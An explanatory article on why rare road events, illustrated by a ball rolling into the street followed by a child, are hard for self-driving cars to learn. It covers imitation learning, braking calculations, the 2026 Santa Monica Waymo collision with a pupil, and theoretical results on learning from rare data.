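# Rare road events missing from self-driving cars' training data, and the example of a ball followed by a child

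## How a self-driving car learns, and what the ball and the child demand of it

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. The engineering body SAE International sorts vehicles into six levels, from no automation to full automation, and counts the top three as automated driving systems. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which companies such as Waymo, a sister company of Google, run on city streets with nobody at the wheel. Much of their software learns from recordings of real driving, which contain plenty of lane changes and red lights but very few dangerous or strange moments. The usual example of a moment missing from the recordings is a ball rolling into the road with a child running after it.

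### From sensors to steering

Most robotaxis carry three types of sensor. Cameras supply colour and detail, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar uses laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Many also carry a detailed map of the streets they serve. Waymo's fifth-generation car has radar on both bumpers, on the hood and near the taillights, with camera systems on top, according to BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* (2026). Tesla relies on cameras alone, which most experts and rivals consider too unreliable, according to *Robo-Taxi von Google-Schwester fährt Kind an* in the German newspaper MOPO.

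Software then turns those signals into movement. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) divides this work into perceiving the surroundings, locating the car on a map, planning a path and controlling the motion. Engineers commonly add a prediction step between perceiving and planning to forecast where everything around the car will be in the next few seconds.

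On a street with parked cars on both sides, a self-driving car's perception system detects a ball 20 metres ahead, rolling from right to left. The prediction system calculates from its motion that the ball will have left the lane in two seconds. The planning system then computes a path and speed that avoid the ball, which may require no change. In that case, every system has done its job, but the car is still heading at full speed for the spot where a child may appear. In its simplest form, prediction covers only objects that the perception system has already detected, and it has not detected a child. Engineers can add a rule for hidden road users, but they must first anticipate the need for it.

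An end-to-end model replaces this chain with one neural network that turns sensor data into a driving path. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving* gives the usual reason for the change, which is that systems with separate components can struggle when a situation differs from their training data. The chip maker NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, from November 2025, is an end-to-end vision-language-action model, meaning that it takes in camera images, can reason in words and outputs a path. According to *Training Cars to Reason*, it receives two seconds of video from each of four cameras, together with text commands and the car's recent positions, and returns a path for the next 6.4 seconds along with its written reasoning. Perception, prediction and planning still happen inside the network, but it need not contain a list of objects that includes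 "ball". Its designers cannot tell from the code whether it has learned to slow down for balls.

### Learning by imitation

Engineers train these networks largely by imitation. They record people driving, pairing the sensor data from each moment with what the driver did in the next few seconds. The network receives the sensor data and outputs a path. A program measures how far this path is from the one the driver took, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, to bring the next path a little closer. After enough repetitions, the network drives much as the recorded people did.

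Developers use the same measure to grade the finished model. Alpamayo 2 Super, a later NVIDIA model with 34 billion internal numbers and up to seven cameras, proposed six paths for each of 1,434 difficult samples. NVIDIA reports that the closest of the six was, on average, 0.911 metres from the recorded path.

Learning by imitation means nobody has to write a rule about balls, but the recordings show what the driver did and not why. Suppose a recorded driver sees a ball and lifts off the accelerator. The network gets a street scene with a ball somewhere in it and a path along which the car slows. Nothing marks the ball as the cause. Given thousands of such clips with little in common except the ball, training would probably single it out. Given two or three, the network might instead link the slowing to a parked van. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by NVIDIA researchers, reports that end-to-end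 models trained by imitation remain brittle in rare, safety-critical situations, where examples are sparse and the models' grasp of cause and effect is limited.

### Edge cases, the long tail and out-of-distribution events

People in the industry loosely call such situations edge cases. Jeremy Carlson, who leads research on autonomous driving at S&P Global Mobility, described them to Tech Brew as odd or unique examples that a driver is unlikely to meet in regular driving. By that description, school buses are not edge cases because they are common, even though Waymo's cars have had trouble with them.

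Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, defines an edge case in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, whether or not it is rare on the road. An ice cream truck in winter can be an edge case, and so can a school bus if the recordings held too few of them. He accepts the awkward consequence that every mistake a car makes without an equipment fault counts as an edge case, so the term is not much use for predicting where a car will fail. But it helps engineers focus on the training data, which they can do something about, rather than on whether onlookers find the event strange.

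"Out-of-distribution" is the statistical term for a situation unlike the system's training data. Koopman pictures that data as clusters of points on a chart, one for dry roads and one for wet roads. A road still damp after a rainstorm lies between the clusters, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as dry or wet. A flooded or frozen road lies far outside both, so the system has no basis for a response.

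The long tail is the many kinds of event that are each rare but together make up a large share of the risk. The name comes from a graph on which a few common events form a tall hump and the rare ones trail off to the side. An event in the tail can occur in ordinary traffic and still be absent from the recordings. Koopman compares this to a lottery, where a record of a million Powerball tickets will probably contain no jackpot, though jackpots exist.

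Training data can also lack certain objects or conditions. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations where drivers must give way to crossing jets, and few training sets will include such a sign. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

Gaps in training data are hardest to spot when everything in view is familiar and only the combination is new. For example, a person might be standing with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding a loose pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but a car that recognises all of them can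 still do the wrong thing.

The ball and the child are the same kind of case as the stop sign. Balls, children and parked cars are ordinary things, and a ball in a residential street does not look like an anomaly. The case is difficult because the car has to infer from the ball that someone out of sight may follow it. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, made a related distinction in an interview with Tech Brew. He thinks general-purpose vision software copes fairly well with perceptual edge cases, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball, but he considers cases that depend on human behaviour trickier because they require reasoning.

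### Where the example comes from

The example has appeared in writing about self-driving cars since at least 2012. That year *Self-driving cars*, a white paper by KPMG and the Center for Automotive Research, said that a person who sees a ball roll onto a road might expect a child to follow, but that artificial intelligence "cannot yet provide that level of inferential thinking". The paper lists this under perception, as a limit of sensor-based systems, though a car with perfect sensors would have the same problem.

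In *Self driving cars and the child-ball problem* (2015), John Adams quoted the remark and judged that progress had already made it outdated. He wrote that programming a car to anticipate the child was the easy part and that the car's response was the tricky part. Melanie Mitchell made nearly the opposite point in *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (The Next Web, 2021; first published in Aeon). She gave the expectation that a child or a dog will follow the ball as an example of the common sense that AI systems lacked.

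The two disagree less than they seem to. A programmer can write the rule "after a ball, expect a child" in an afternoon, and *Planning Automated Driving with Accident Experience Referencing and Common-sense Inferencing* (2023) proposes a nearly identical rule, about a boy chasing a football, as one entry in a store of driving knowledge. Mitchell was worried about the countless similar inferences that nobody has written down. None of these works reports a trial with an actual ball.

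### Three demands

When a ball rolls into the road, a self-driving car has a few seconds to notice it, infer that a child its sensors can't yet detect may be following, and act early enough to keep the child from harm. Succeeding at one of these steps doesn't guarantee succeeding at the next.

The most obvious failures occur when a car's software does not recognize what is on the road. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Plastic bags hung from the handlebars, and the software at first could not identify what was in front of the car, according to CarSifu's *Self-driving car from Google's Waymo company runs over dog*.

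A self-driving car can detect a ball correctly and still fail to infer that a child may follow. In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind of inference, using clues other than a ball. They collected 523 driving scenarios in which something visible, such as the sudden brake lights of the car ahead, precedes a danger that is still hidden. Experts marked when the clue appeared, when the danger came into view and when the collision or near-collision happened. The median gap between the clue and the visible danger was 1.63 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph covers about 22 metres. The clue appeared about 2.9 seconds before the collision or near-collision, and the danger came into view about 1.5 seconds before it, so a driver who reads the clue has roughly twice as long to respond.

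Liu and colleagues then gave several vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words, only the frames from before the danger appeared. Each model had to describe the scene, pick out the clue, name the likely danger and recommend an action. Another AI model graded the answers from 0 to 1. Before any extra training, Qwen3-VL-8B was the best at naming the danger, with a score of 0.36. Training on driving data, including these scenarios, raised its score for the recommended action from 0.60 to 0.81, but its score for naming the danger rose only to 0.39, a change well inside the margin of error. Recommending a sensible action without identifying the danger might be enough when there is a ball in the street, since the car would still slow down, but it is less reassuring when the next clue looks different.

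*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar break between one step and the next in 500 images of roads in Bangladesh. Three models judged correctly whether a hazard was present in 88 to 89% of the images, which is what a program would score by answering "yes" every time. They judged correctly whether the danger was immediate or might emerge later in only 1.6% to 12.4% of cases, although always answering "later" would have scored 81%. They chose exactly the right set of defensive actions less than 2% of the time. That measure is strict, because every action had to match, and these were small general-purpose models looking at still images, very different from the software of a working robotaxi. Even so, their good scores for spotting hazards were a poor guide to how well they would judge the timing of the danger or choose a response.

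A system can also make the correct inference too late. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B took 2.35 seconds to produce its full chain of reasoning on data-centre hardware, longer than the median 1.63 seconds between the clue and the visible danger. A production system would have to run much faster.

The best-documented case of a self-driving car detecting a child and still hitting them happened near an elementary school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. The child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, into the path of a driverless Waymo. The Independent's *Waymo hits child near California elementary school* quotes the company as saying that the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary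 school* (2026). The child had minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, based on federal records.

No ball was reported, but other clues were visible. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). BGR reported that one of the agency's questions is whether the car showed the caution that a school area calls for. Waymo responded that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have struck the child at about 14 mph. That is a strong point in favour of the car's braking, but it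 leaves open whether a careful driver, seeing the school and the SUV, would have been going slower to begin with.

The example of the ball and the child appears to have remained an illustration. No crash between a driverless car and a child chasing a ball seems to be on the public record, and neither the ten risk categories of Liu and colleagues nor the twelve hazard categories of Al Maruf and colleagues include a ball. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxi Stops for Kids Chasing Dogs Chasing Ball into Street* (2025) describes a video of the nearest real event, which Waymo publicised in June 2025. Parked vehicles blocked much of the view. A ball went into the street, two small dogs ran after it, and children ran after the dogs. The car braked suddenly and hit nobody, but by this account it braked when the first dog, already visible, ran out.

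## What the car should do when the ball appears

Before an engineer can fix a car's response to a ball in the road, she has to decide what the right response is, preferably in numbers. Imitation learning doesn't provide the answer, because drivers respond differently. Some recorded drivers will have braked hard, some will have lifted off the accelerator, and some will have driven on without causing harm because no child came. A network trained on all of them learns a blend of their habits. If the engineer writes down the required response before gathering any data, she can discard the recordings in which the driver did too little, and nobody can later change the pass mark so that the car passes.

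### From approach speed to impact speed

Suppose the ball has crossed the road and a child appears 10 metres in front of the car. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, losing 7 metres per second of speed every second (7 m/s²).

During the reaction time *t* the car holds its initial speed *v₀* and covers *v₀t* metres. Whatever is left of the distance *d* is available for braking. Constant braking at a rate *a* over a distance *s* lowers the square of the speed by 2*as*, so the car reaches the child at a speed of

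*v* = √(*v₀*² − 2*a*(*d* − *v₀t*))

If the quantity under the root is zero or negative, the car stops in time. If *v₀t* is larger than *d*, the car arrives at full speed before the brakes come on.

At 25 mph (11.2 m/s), the car travels 5.6 metres before braking and has 4.4 metres left to stop. It hits the child at 7.9 m/s, or about 18 mph. At 17 mph (7.6 m/s), it travels 3.8 metres before braking, brakes for another 4.1 metres, and stops 2 metres short of the child.

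| Approach speed | Distance covered while reacting | Total distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 3.8 m | 7.9 m | stops in time |
| 20 mph | 4.5 m | 10.2 m | 4 mph |
| 25 mph | 5.6 m | 14.5 m | 18 mph |
| 30 mph | 6.7 m | 19.6 m | 26 mph |

Raising the approach speed from 20 to 25 mph raises the impact speed by 14 mph. The faster car covers more of the 10 metres before it brakes, and the impact happens before the last part of its braking distance, where speed drops fastest per metre.

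Reacting faster helps less than driving slower. If the car approaches at 25 mph, halving its reaction time to 0.25 seconds would cut the impact speed from 18 mph to 11 mph. A human driver who takes a full second to react but approaches at 17 mph would also hit the child at 11 mph. Most of the benefit therefore comes from slowing down when the ball appears, before the child is visible.

The car usually has time to slow down, though not much. In the scenarios that Liu and colleagues collected, the median gap between the clue and the visible danger was 1.63 seconds. If the car takes 0.5 seconds to react to the ball, it has 1.13 seconds to slow from 25 mph to 17, so it must brake at about 3.2 m/s². Passengers would notice, but this is less than half as hard as the braking in the emergency stop. In half of the scenarios the car would have even less time, and a car that spent two seconds reasoning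 about the ball would use up more than the median gap before it began to slow down.

Whether 17 mph is safe depends on the distance and the road surface. If the child appears only 5 metres ahead, the car hits at 14 mph. If the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it hits at about 6 mph even with the full 10 metres. A usable requirement therefore bases the speed on the distance at which a child might first become visible. When a ball comes out from behind an obstruction, the car should slow until it could stop within that distance, and hold that speed until it can see that nobody is coming. Some developers apply such rules wherever the view is blocked, even without a ball.

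### Braking for a child who may not come

Most balls that roll into a road probably have no child directly behind them, and many things that look like balls are plastic bags. Each time a car slows for one, it causes a little delay and discomfort and a small risk that the driver behind will run into it. Whether it should slow anyway depends on how likely a child is to follow and how bad each outcome would be.

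The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the decision. Hitting a child at 18 mph does 1,000 units of harm, and a low-speed bump from behind does 20. Easing down to 17 mph causes a bump once in 10,000 times, and its expected harm is 0.01 units, including delay. Braking hard to a standstill causes a bump once in 50 times, and its expected harm is 0.5 units, including delay and discomfort. In this example, the hard stop always protects the child. Easing down protects nine children in ten, and the tenth steps out too close and suffers 250 units of harm. The expected harm of each choice is then as follows.

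| What the car sees, and the chance of a child entering its path | Hold 25 mph | Ease down to 17 mph | Brake hard to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plastic bag in the wind (1 in 1,000,000) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| A ball from between parked cars (1 in 100) | 10 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| A ball, and small feet visible under a van (1 in 10) | 100 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Given these numbers, the car should ignore the bag, slow gently for the ball and stop for the feet. Slowing gently is better than holding speed whenever the chance of a child exceeds roughly 1 in 100,000, so the car should do it even if almost no balls are followed by a child. Hard braking becomes the best choice only above about 1 in 50. Stopping hard for a thousand plastic bags would cause 500 units of harm in total, half as much as hitting a child.

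Figures on the harm caused by false alarms are hard to find. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026 up to early October, and its car was standing still in 82 of them. More than 80% of the crashes caused no apparent injuries. But the count of stationary cars doesn't separate those waiting at a red light from those that had braked for a bag, so it is of little use for judging unnecessary braking.

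*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) is more relevant, though its sample is much smaller. It describes three events, some real and some simulated, in which a pedestrian or cyclist ran into a Waymo at low speed. In each one, the car had just slowed and stopped in a way the other person may not have expected.

In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), which describes Waymo's main test of emergency responses, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues explain that a car that stops or swerves to avoid one road user may cause someone else to hit it. They do not estimate that risk, because doing so would mean predicting how other people behave. The omission matters little when testing last-moment reactions to a visible child, since almost any bump from behind is better than hitting the child, but it matters more when deciding whether to brake for a ball, because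 usually no one follows the ball into the road.

The table also lends some support to Adams's view that the response is harder to program than the inference. The inference supplies only the probability that a child will follow the ball. Someone still has to decide how many seconds of delay, or how many dented bumpers, are worth a given reduction in the risk to a child. Roff (2018) makes a similar but broader argument in *The folly of trolleys*. She thinks the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whom a vehicle should hit when it must hit someone, has drawn attention away from design choices that matter more morally, and she looks for those choices in the mathematics by which the cars learn. A ball in the road illustrates her point, because the weights a designer gives to delay and injury determine how fast the car is going when the child runs out, even though nobody has to choose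 a victim.

### The Santa Monica collision

The Santa Monica collision of January 2026 is a real test of these ideas, though it involved no ball. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, is the fullest official account. According to the report, the empty Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school at about 8:30 a.m. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north. On the other side of the street, five vehicles were queuing southbound for a stop sign.

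A nine-year-old girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead, into the northbound lane. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She had come from the car's left, so she had already crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb. In their early accounts, NHTSA and Waymo said she ran out from behind a double-parked or stopped SUV. The NTSB places the SUV in an ordinary queue of traffic, which is common outside schools in the morning. Police said she had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard on duty, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

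The NTSB gives no impact speed. Both the figure of under 6 mph and the estimate of 14 mph for an attentive human come from Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026).

Under the same assumptions as before, a car that brakes from 17 mph and hits the child at 6 mph first detected the child about 7.4 metres away. A human driver with equally good brakes would hit the child at 14 mph if they started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car did. This is a modest claim about reaction times, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it.

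### Waymo's model driver

The 14 mph figure comes from a computer model of a human driver. Waymo calls its reference model NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict", meaning a driver who is sober and watching the hazard when it develops. The model measures response time from when something surprising begins to happen, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. The model driver's response time depends on how quickly the surprise unfolds. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) explains that people respond quickly if a car ahead brakes abruptly and take longer if a situation develops slowly.

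Kusano and colleagues turn this into a formula by fitting a straight line to data from human drivers who were watching the road. The line gives the response time for any length of surprise, and moving it up or down makes the model driver slower or faster. Waymo uses a faster model driver as the benchmark for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. Once the model driver responds, the braking increases at a steady rate to a maximum, as described in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models. Waymo also simulates swerves to the left and right and counts whichever of the three manoeuvres turns out best, although a real driver would have to choose one without knowing the result.

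The benchmark is demanding in several ways. Kusano and colleagues say that no living driver performs at this level, because everyone looks away from the road sometimes. They also use a stricter threshold for children, counting a simulated impact as a serious injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury reaches 1.5%, compared with 10% for other pedestrians.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested the model driver in reconstructions of real fatal crashes. In the 16 simulated conflicts, the model driver cut the risk of serious injury by 84% and Waymo's software cut it by 93%. Waymo employees did all of the work and 16 conflicts is a small sample, but the software did better than the model driver in every one.

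Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between staying out of a conflict and responding to one that has already begun, and they use the model of a human driver to measure only the response. A driver who slows down on seeing a row of stopped cars outside a school is staying out of a conflict. Waymo's comparison puts the human "in this same situation", which appears to mean already moving at 17 mph when the girl comes into view. If so, the model driver starts at the speed the car chose, and the comparison cannot show whether that speed was sensible.

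### How fast a careful driver would have been going

Koopman makes this his main objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He would compare the car with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks, and he thinks such a driver expects a child to step out between vehicles at drop-off time. He told Axios for *Robot vs. human* (2026) that reaction speed is only part of safe driving, since young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. He added that a careful driver might have taken another street.

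Waymo's own numbers strongly support his objection. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph lowers the square of a car's speed by 17² − 6², or 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car approaching at up to 15.9 mph. The car would therefore have avoided the collision if it had been going about 1 mph slower. This calculation holds for any steady rate of braking and ignores the extra metres that a slower car saves while reacting. On the assumptions used above, a human who reacted 0.3 seconds later than the car would have needed to be going about 13 mph to stop in time.

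It is unclear whether the car was breaking the speed limit. The collision happened where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably above 15 mph moments earlier, while still inside that zone. It may have been, but the published facts also fit a car that left the zone at 15 mph and sped up normally over the next 5 metres before it detected the girl. In that case the car obeyed both limits but was speeding up beside a queue of vehicles outside a school, where a careful driver would probably have waited. Koopman acknowledges that outsiders do not know whether the car had adapted its driving to the school at all.

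Human drivers change their behaviour once they expect trouble, and researchers who model reactions to surprise may have to filter this out. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025) uses data from a driving-simulator study in Guelph, Canada, in which 52 people each faced three conflicts at intersections. Response times and collision rates changed significantly with repetition, a sign that the participants had begun to anticipate the conflict, so the modellers kept only each person's first response. That makes sense for a model of surprise, but such a model contains little of the anticipation an experienced driver relies on in a school street.

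Many real drivers are less careful than Koopman's. Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones while many humans do not, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more. According to the formula, a human driving at the posted 25 mph, with the slower reaction implied by Waymo's figure, would have covered the whole 7.4 metres before braking and hit her at full speed. The impact speed depends on how fast the human in the comparison approaches. It is zero for an approach at 13 mph, 14 mph for one at 17 mph, and 25 mph for one at 25 mph. Waymo's result is therefore good evidence that its car reacts quickly but weak evidence that it drove as a careful person would have.

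Federal investigators at NHTSA are examining the car's approach as well as its braking. They are looking at how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether they obey posted speed limits, and at what the car did after the impact. They asked Waymo how its cars detect children and groups of children, how often the cars have driven through school zones, and what decisions led to the collision. They also asked for video of the 30 seconds before contact, which would show whether the car had slowed for the queue. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions, but the spaces for answers are blank.

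The NTSB said in March that it was still investigating every aspect of the crash and would determine a probable cause. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry into Waymo, over school buses, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The article also mentions the Santa Monica investigation but reports no outcome. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion about whether 17 mph was too fast.

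## Why more ordinary driving data teaches so little about rare events

An engineer who wants the car to slow from 25 to 17 mph for a ball might start with the simplest remedy, recording more driving and retraining the network. The new recordings will contain more balls, but also more ordinary traffic in the same proportion as before, which interferes with learning about balls. Researchers and companies disagree about how much it interferes, and so about whether enough miles could make up for it.

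### Learning from an average

Engineers call the gap between the network's path and the recorded driver's path the loss. For each of the network's internal numbers, a program calculates how quickly the loss would change if that number increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. The training procedure draws a small batch of clips, averages their gradients, shifts every internal number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next batch. Engineers call this stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because the clips in each batch are chosen at random.

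An event that appears in a fraction *p* of the clips has a weight of only *p* in the average error, however dangerous it is. Suppose one clip in a million shows a ball and the recorded driver eases down to 17 mph. After three seconds, a car that ignores the ball and holds 25 mph is about 7 metres ahead of where the driver was. That error raises the average over all clips by only about 0.007 millimetres. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road. A network could get that scene wrong every time and still have a very low average error.

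If a batch holds 1,000 clips, 999 batches in 1,000 will contain no ball. Each of those batches still changes every number inside the model, including the ones that affect how it responds to balls.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, calculate how much noise the irrelevant clips add. They divide clips into normal ones and rare, safety-critical ones, and compare two ways of estimating the average gradient from the same random draw. The first uses the gradient of every clip, while the second counts the gradient of each normal clip as zero.

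Let *Y* be the gradient that one clip gives for one internal number, and let E stand for the average over all driving. *N* is 1 for a normal clip and 0 otherwise, and *C* is 1 for a critical clip and 0 otherwise. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- Normal clips cancel out on average, so E[*Y* × *N*] = 0.
- The squared size of the gradient has nothing to do with whether a clip is critical, so E[*Y*² × *C*] = *p* × E[*Y*²].

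Because normal clips cancel out, both estimates are correct on average, and the normal clips add only scatter. The usual measure of scatter is the variance, and the theorem gives

Var(every clip) ≥ (1/*p*) × Var(critical clips only)

The proof starts with the variance for a single clip, which is the average square minus the square of the average. Ignoring the normal clips leaves the average at E[*Y*] but reduces the average square from E[*Y*²] to *p* × E[*Y*²]. The variance becomes *p* × E[*Y*²] − E[*Y*]², which is at most *p* × (E[*Y*²] − E[*Y*]²), or *p* times the variance with every clip included. A larger batch reduces both variances by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

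For an event that appears in one clip in a million, using every clip makes the variance at least a million times larger. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is at least 1,000 times larger. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity because they define rarity as −log₁₀ *p*, so an event with a probability of one in a thousand has a rarity of 3 and one in a million has a rarity of 6. The variance grows in inverse proportion to the probability itself.

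As balls get rarer, the scatter from ordinary traffic can stay the same while the contribution from balls shrinks below it. The theorem compares two estimates, so it doesn't imply that the scatter itself grows, but the effect on the network is as bad as if it did.

The two assumptions, that all clips produce gradients of similar size and that the gradients from ordinary clips cancel out, are hard to satisfy at once. Liu and Feng defend the first mainly for the start of training, when the network's internal numbers are random. But ordinary clips are then teaching the network to stay in its lane, so their gradients don't cancel out. Later in training they roughly cancel out, but by then a ball clip probably produces a larger gradient than an ordinary one, because the network still gets it wrong. If its squared gradient were 100 times larger, the factor of a million would fall to about 10,000.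 Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold strictly in practice, which seems right, since a factor of 10,000 is still a heavy penalty.

Standard methods for rebalancing a dataset can handle ratios of common to rare examples of up to about 1,000 to 1, but in safety-critical perception the ratio often exceeds a million to 1. As a car improves, it also gets into fewer dangerous situations, so its own driving supplies fewer examples of them.

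### Signal against noise

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua are senior executives at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), they calculate how many clips a network needs before it can learn a rare event at all.

The argument uses a simple network with one hidden layer, in which each scene is a list of *d* numbers. Nine clips in ten show variants of one common scene with two equally correct answers, such as an open road where a driver may stay in lane or change lanes. Each recording shows one of the two answers at random. The remaining clips show many different rare scenes, each with a single correct answer. The ball can be treated as one of these rare scenes.

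Each time the ball appears, the update moves the relevant internal number in the right direction. After *T* clips this has happened *pT* times, so the signal grows as *pT*. Common clips also move this number. Even when the network has correctly learned to predict each answer with probability one half, each common clip still produces a correction, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards. These corrections average zero but don't cancel exactly, just as someone who takes *T* random steps typically ends up about √*T* steps from the start. Each correction is spread over *d* directions, and about 1/√*d* of it falls on the relevant one, so the noise grows as √(*T*/*d*).

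Dividing signal by noise gives *p*√(*Td*). For the ball to stand out, this has to be at least about 1, which means

*T* ≥ 1/(*d* × *p*²)

With *d* = 1,000, the requirement looks like this.

| Share of clips showing the event | Clips needed | Examples of the event among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | 10⁵ | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 10⁷ | 100 |
| 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) | 10⁹ | 1,000 |
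| 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | 10¹¹ | 10,000 |

If an event is ten times rarer, the network needs a hundred times as much driving to learn it. Ten times as much driving would supply the same number of examples, but the extra driving also adds noise, so the network needs ten times as many examples as well.

Apart from the factor *d*, this agrees with Liu and Feng. Training a network on only the critical clips would require drawing roughly 1/*p* clips, enough to include a few critical ones, while training it on every clip drawn requires roughly 1/*p*².

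It is much less certain how far the formula applies to a real car. The noise only matters for events rarer than 1 in *d*, because for anything more common the formula gives a requirement of less than one example. With *d* at a million, a one-in-a-million event would need only a million clips. Nobody has established what value of *d* would describe a working driving network. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture, but don't prove, that deep networks do worse than their simple one. The noise is also a problem only while common and rare scenes still share hidden units. In the ideal network they describe, the units that handle rare scenes switch off during common ones, and a unit that is off receives no correction.

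### How fast errors fall

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also claim more broadly that the error of such systems falls no faster than *T* to the power −0.1, where *T* is the amount of data. To derive this, they assume that the rare scenes follow a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of the *i*-th most common scene is proportional to *i* to the power −*β*. They also assume that the network has learned every scene common enough to satisfy the formula, so the remaining error is the combined probability of all the others. This error falls as *T* to the power −(*β* − 1)/(2*β*). The exponent is −0.25 when *β* = 2 and −0.1 when *β* = 1.25.

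They don't measure *β* for driving, and they seem to have chosen 1.25 because it produces an exponent of 0.1. The noise also isn't needed to explain slow progress. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), a popular suggestion is that errors follow a power law because the data, or the tasks a model has to learn, already do. If a network could learn each rare scene from a single example, the exponent for *β* = 1.25 would still be only 0.2. On this account, the heavy tail accounts for much of the slow progress, and the noise halves the exponent from 0.2 to 0.1.

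Small differences in the exponent greatly change how much data is needed. Cutting the error by a factor of *k* takes *k* to the power 1/*α* times as much data, where *α* is the exponent without its minus sign. A hundredfold cut takes about 5 million times the data if *α* is 0.3, which is very expensive, but 10²⁰ times the data if *α* is 0.1, which is infeasible.

The two executives attribute their figure to the "Chinchilla law", a well-known result about language models. But the Chinchilla paper itself, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), gives a different one. For a model with *N* internal numbers trained on *D* words or word fragments, it reports

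loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

The exponent for data is therefore 0.28. A figure just under 0.1 is closer to the 0.095 in the older *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Much of the difference probably comes from the constant 1.69, a floor that no amount of text or computing power can lower, because text is never fully predictable. The 2020 formula has no floor, so fitting it to a curve that is levelling off gives a small exponent.

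Two studies have measured how driving models improve with more data. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zheng, Yang and colleagues used up to 4 million clips, about 30,000 hours, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The distance between the planned and recorded paths fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.188. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a simple end-to-end model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of data. They found that the part of its error above a fixed floor fell with an exponent of about 0.4.

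| Source | What it describes | Exponent | Data needed for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* | Language, no floor | 0.095 | 10²¹ times |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | Upper end of their claimed range | 0.1 | 10²⁰ times |
| Zheng and colleagues | Driving, no floor | 0.188 | 40 billion times |
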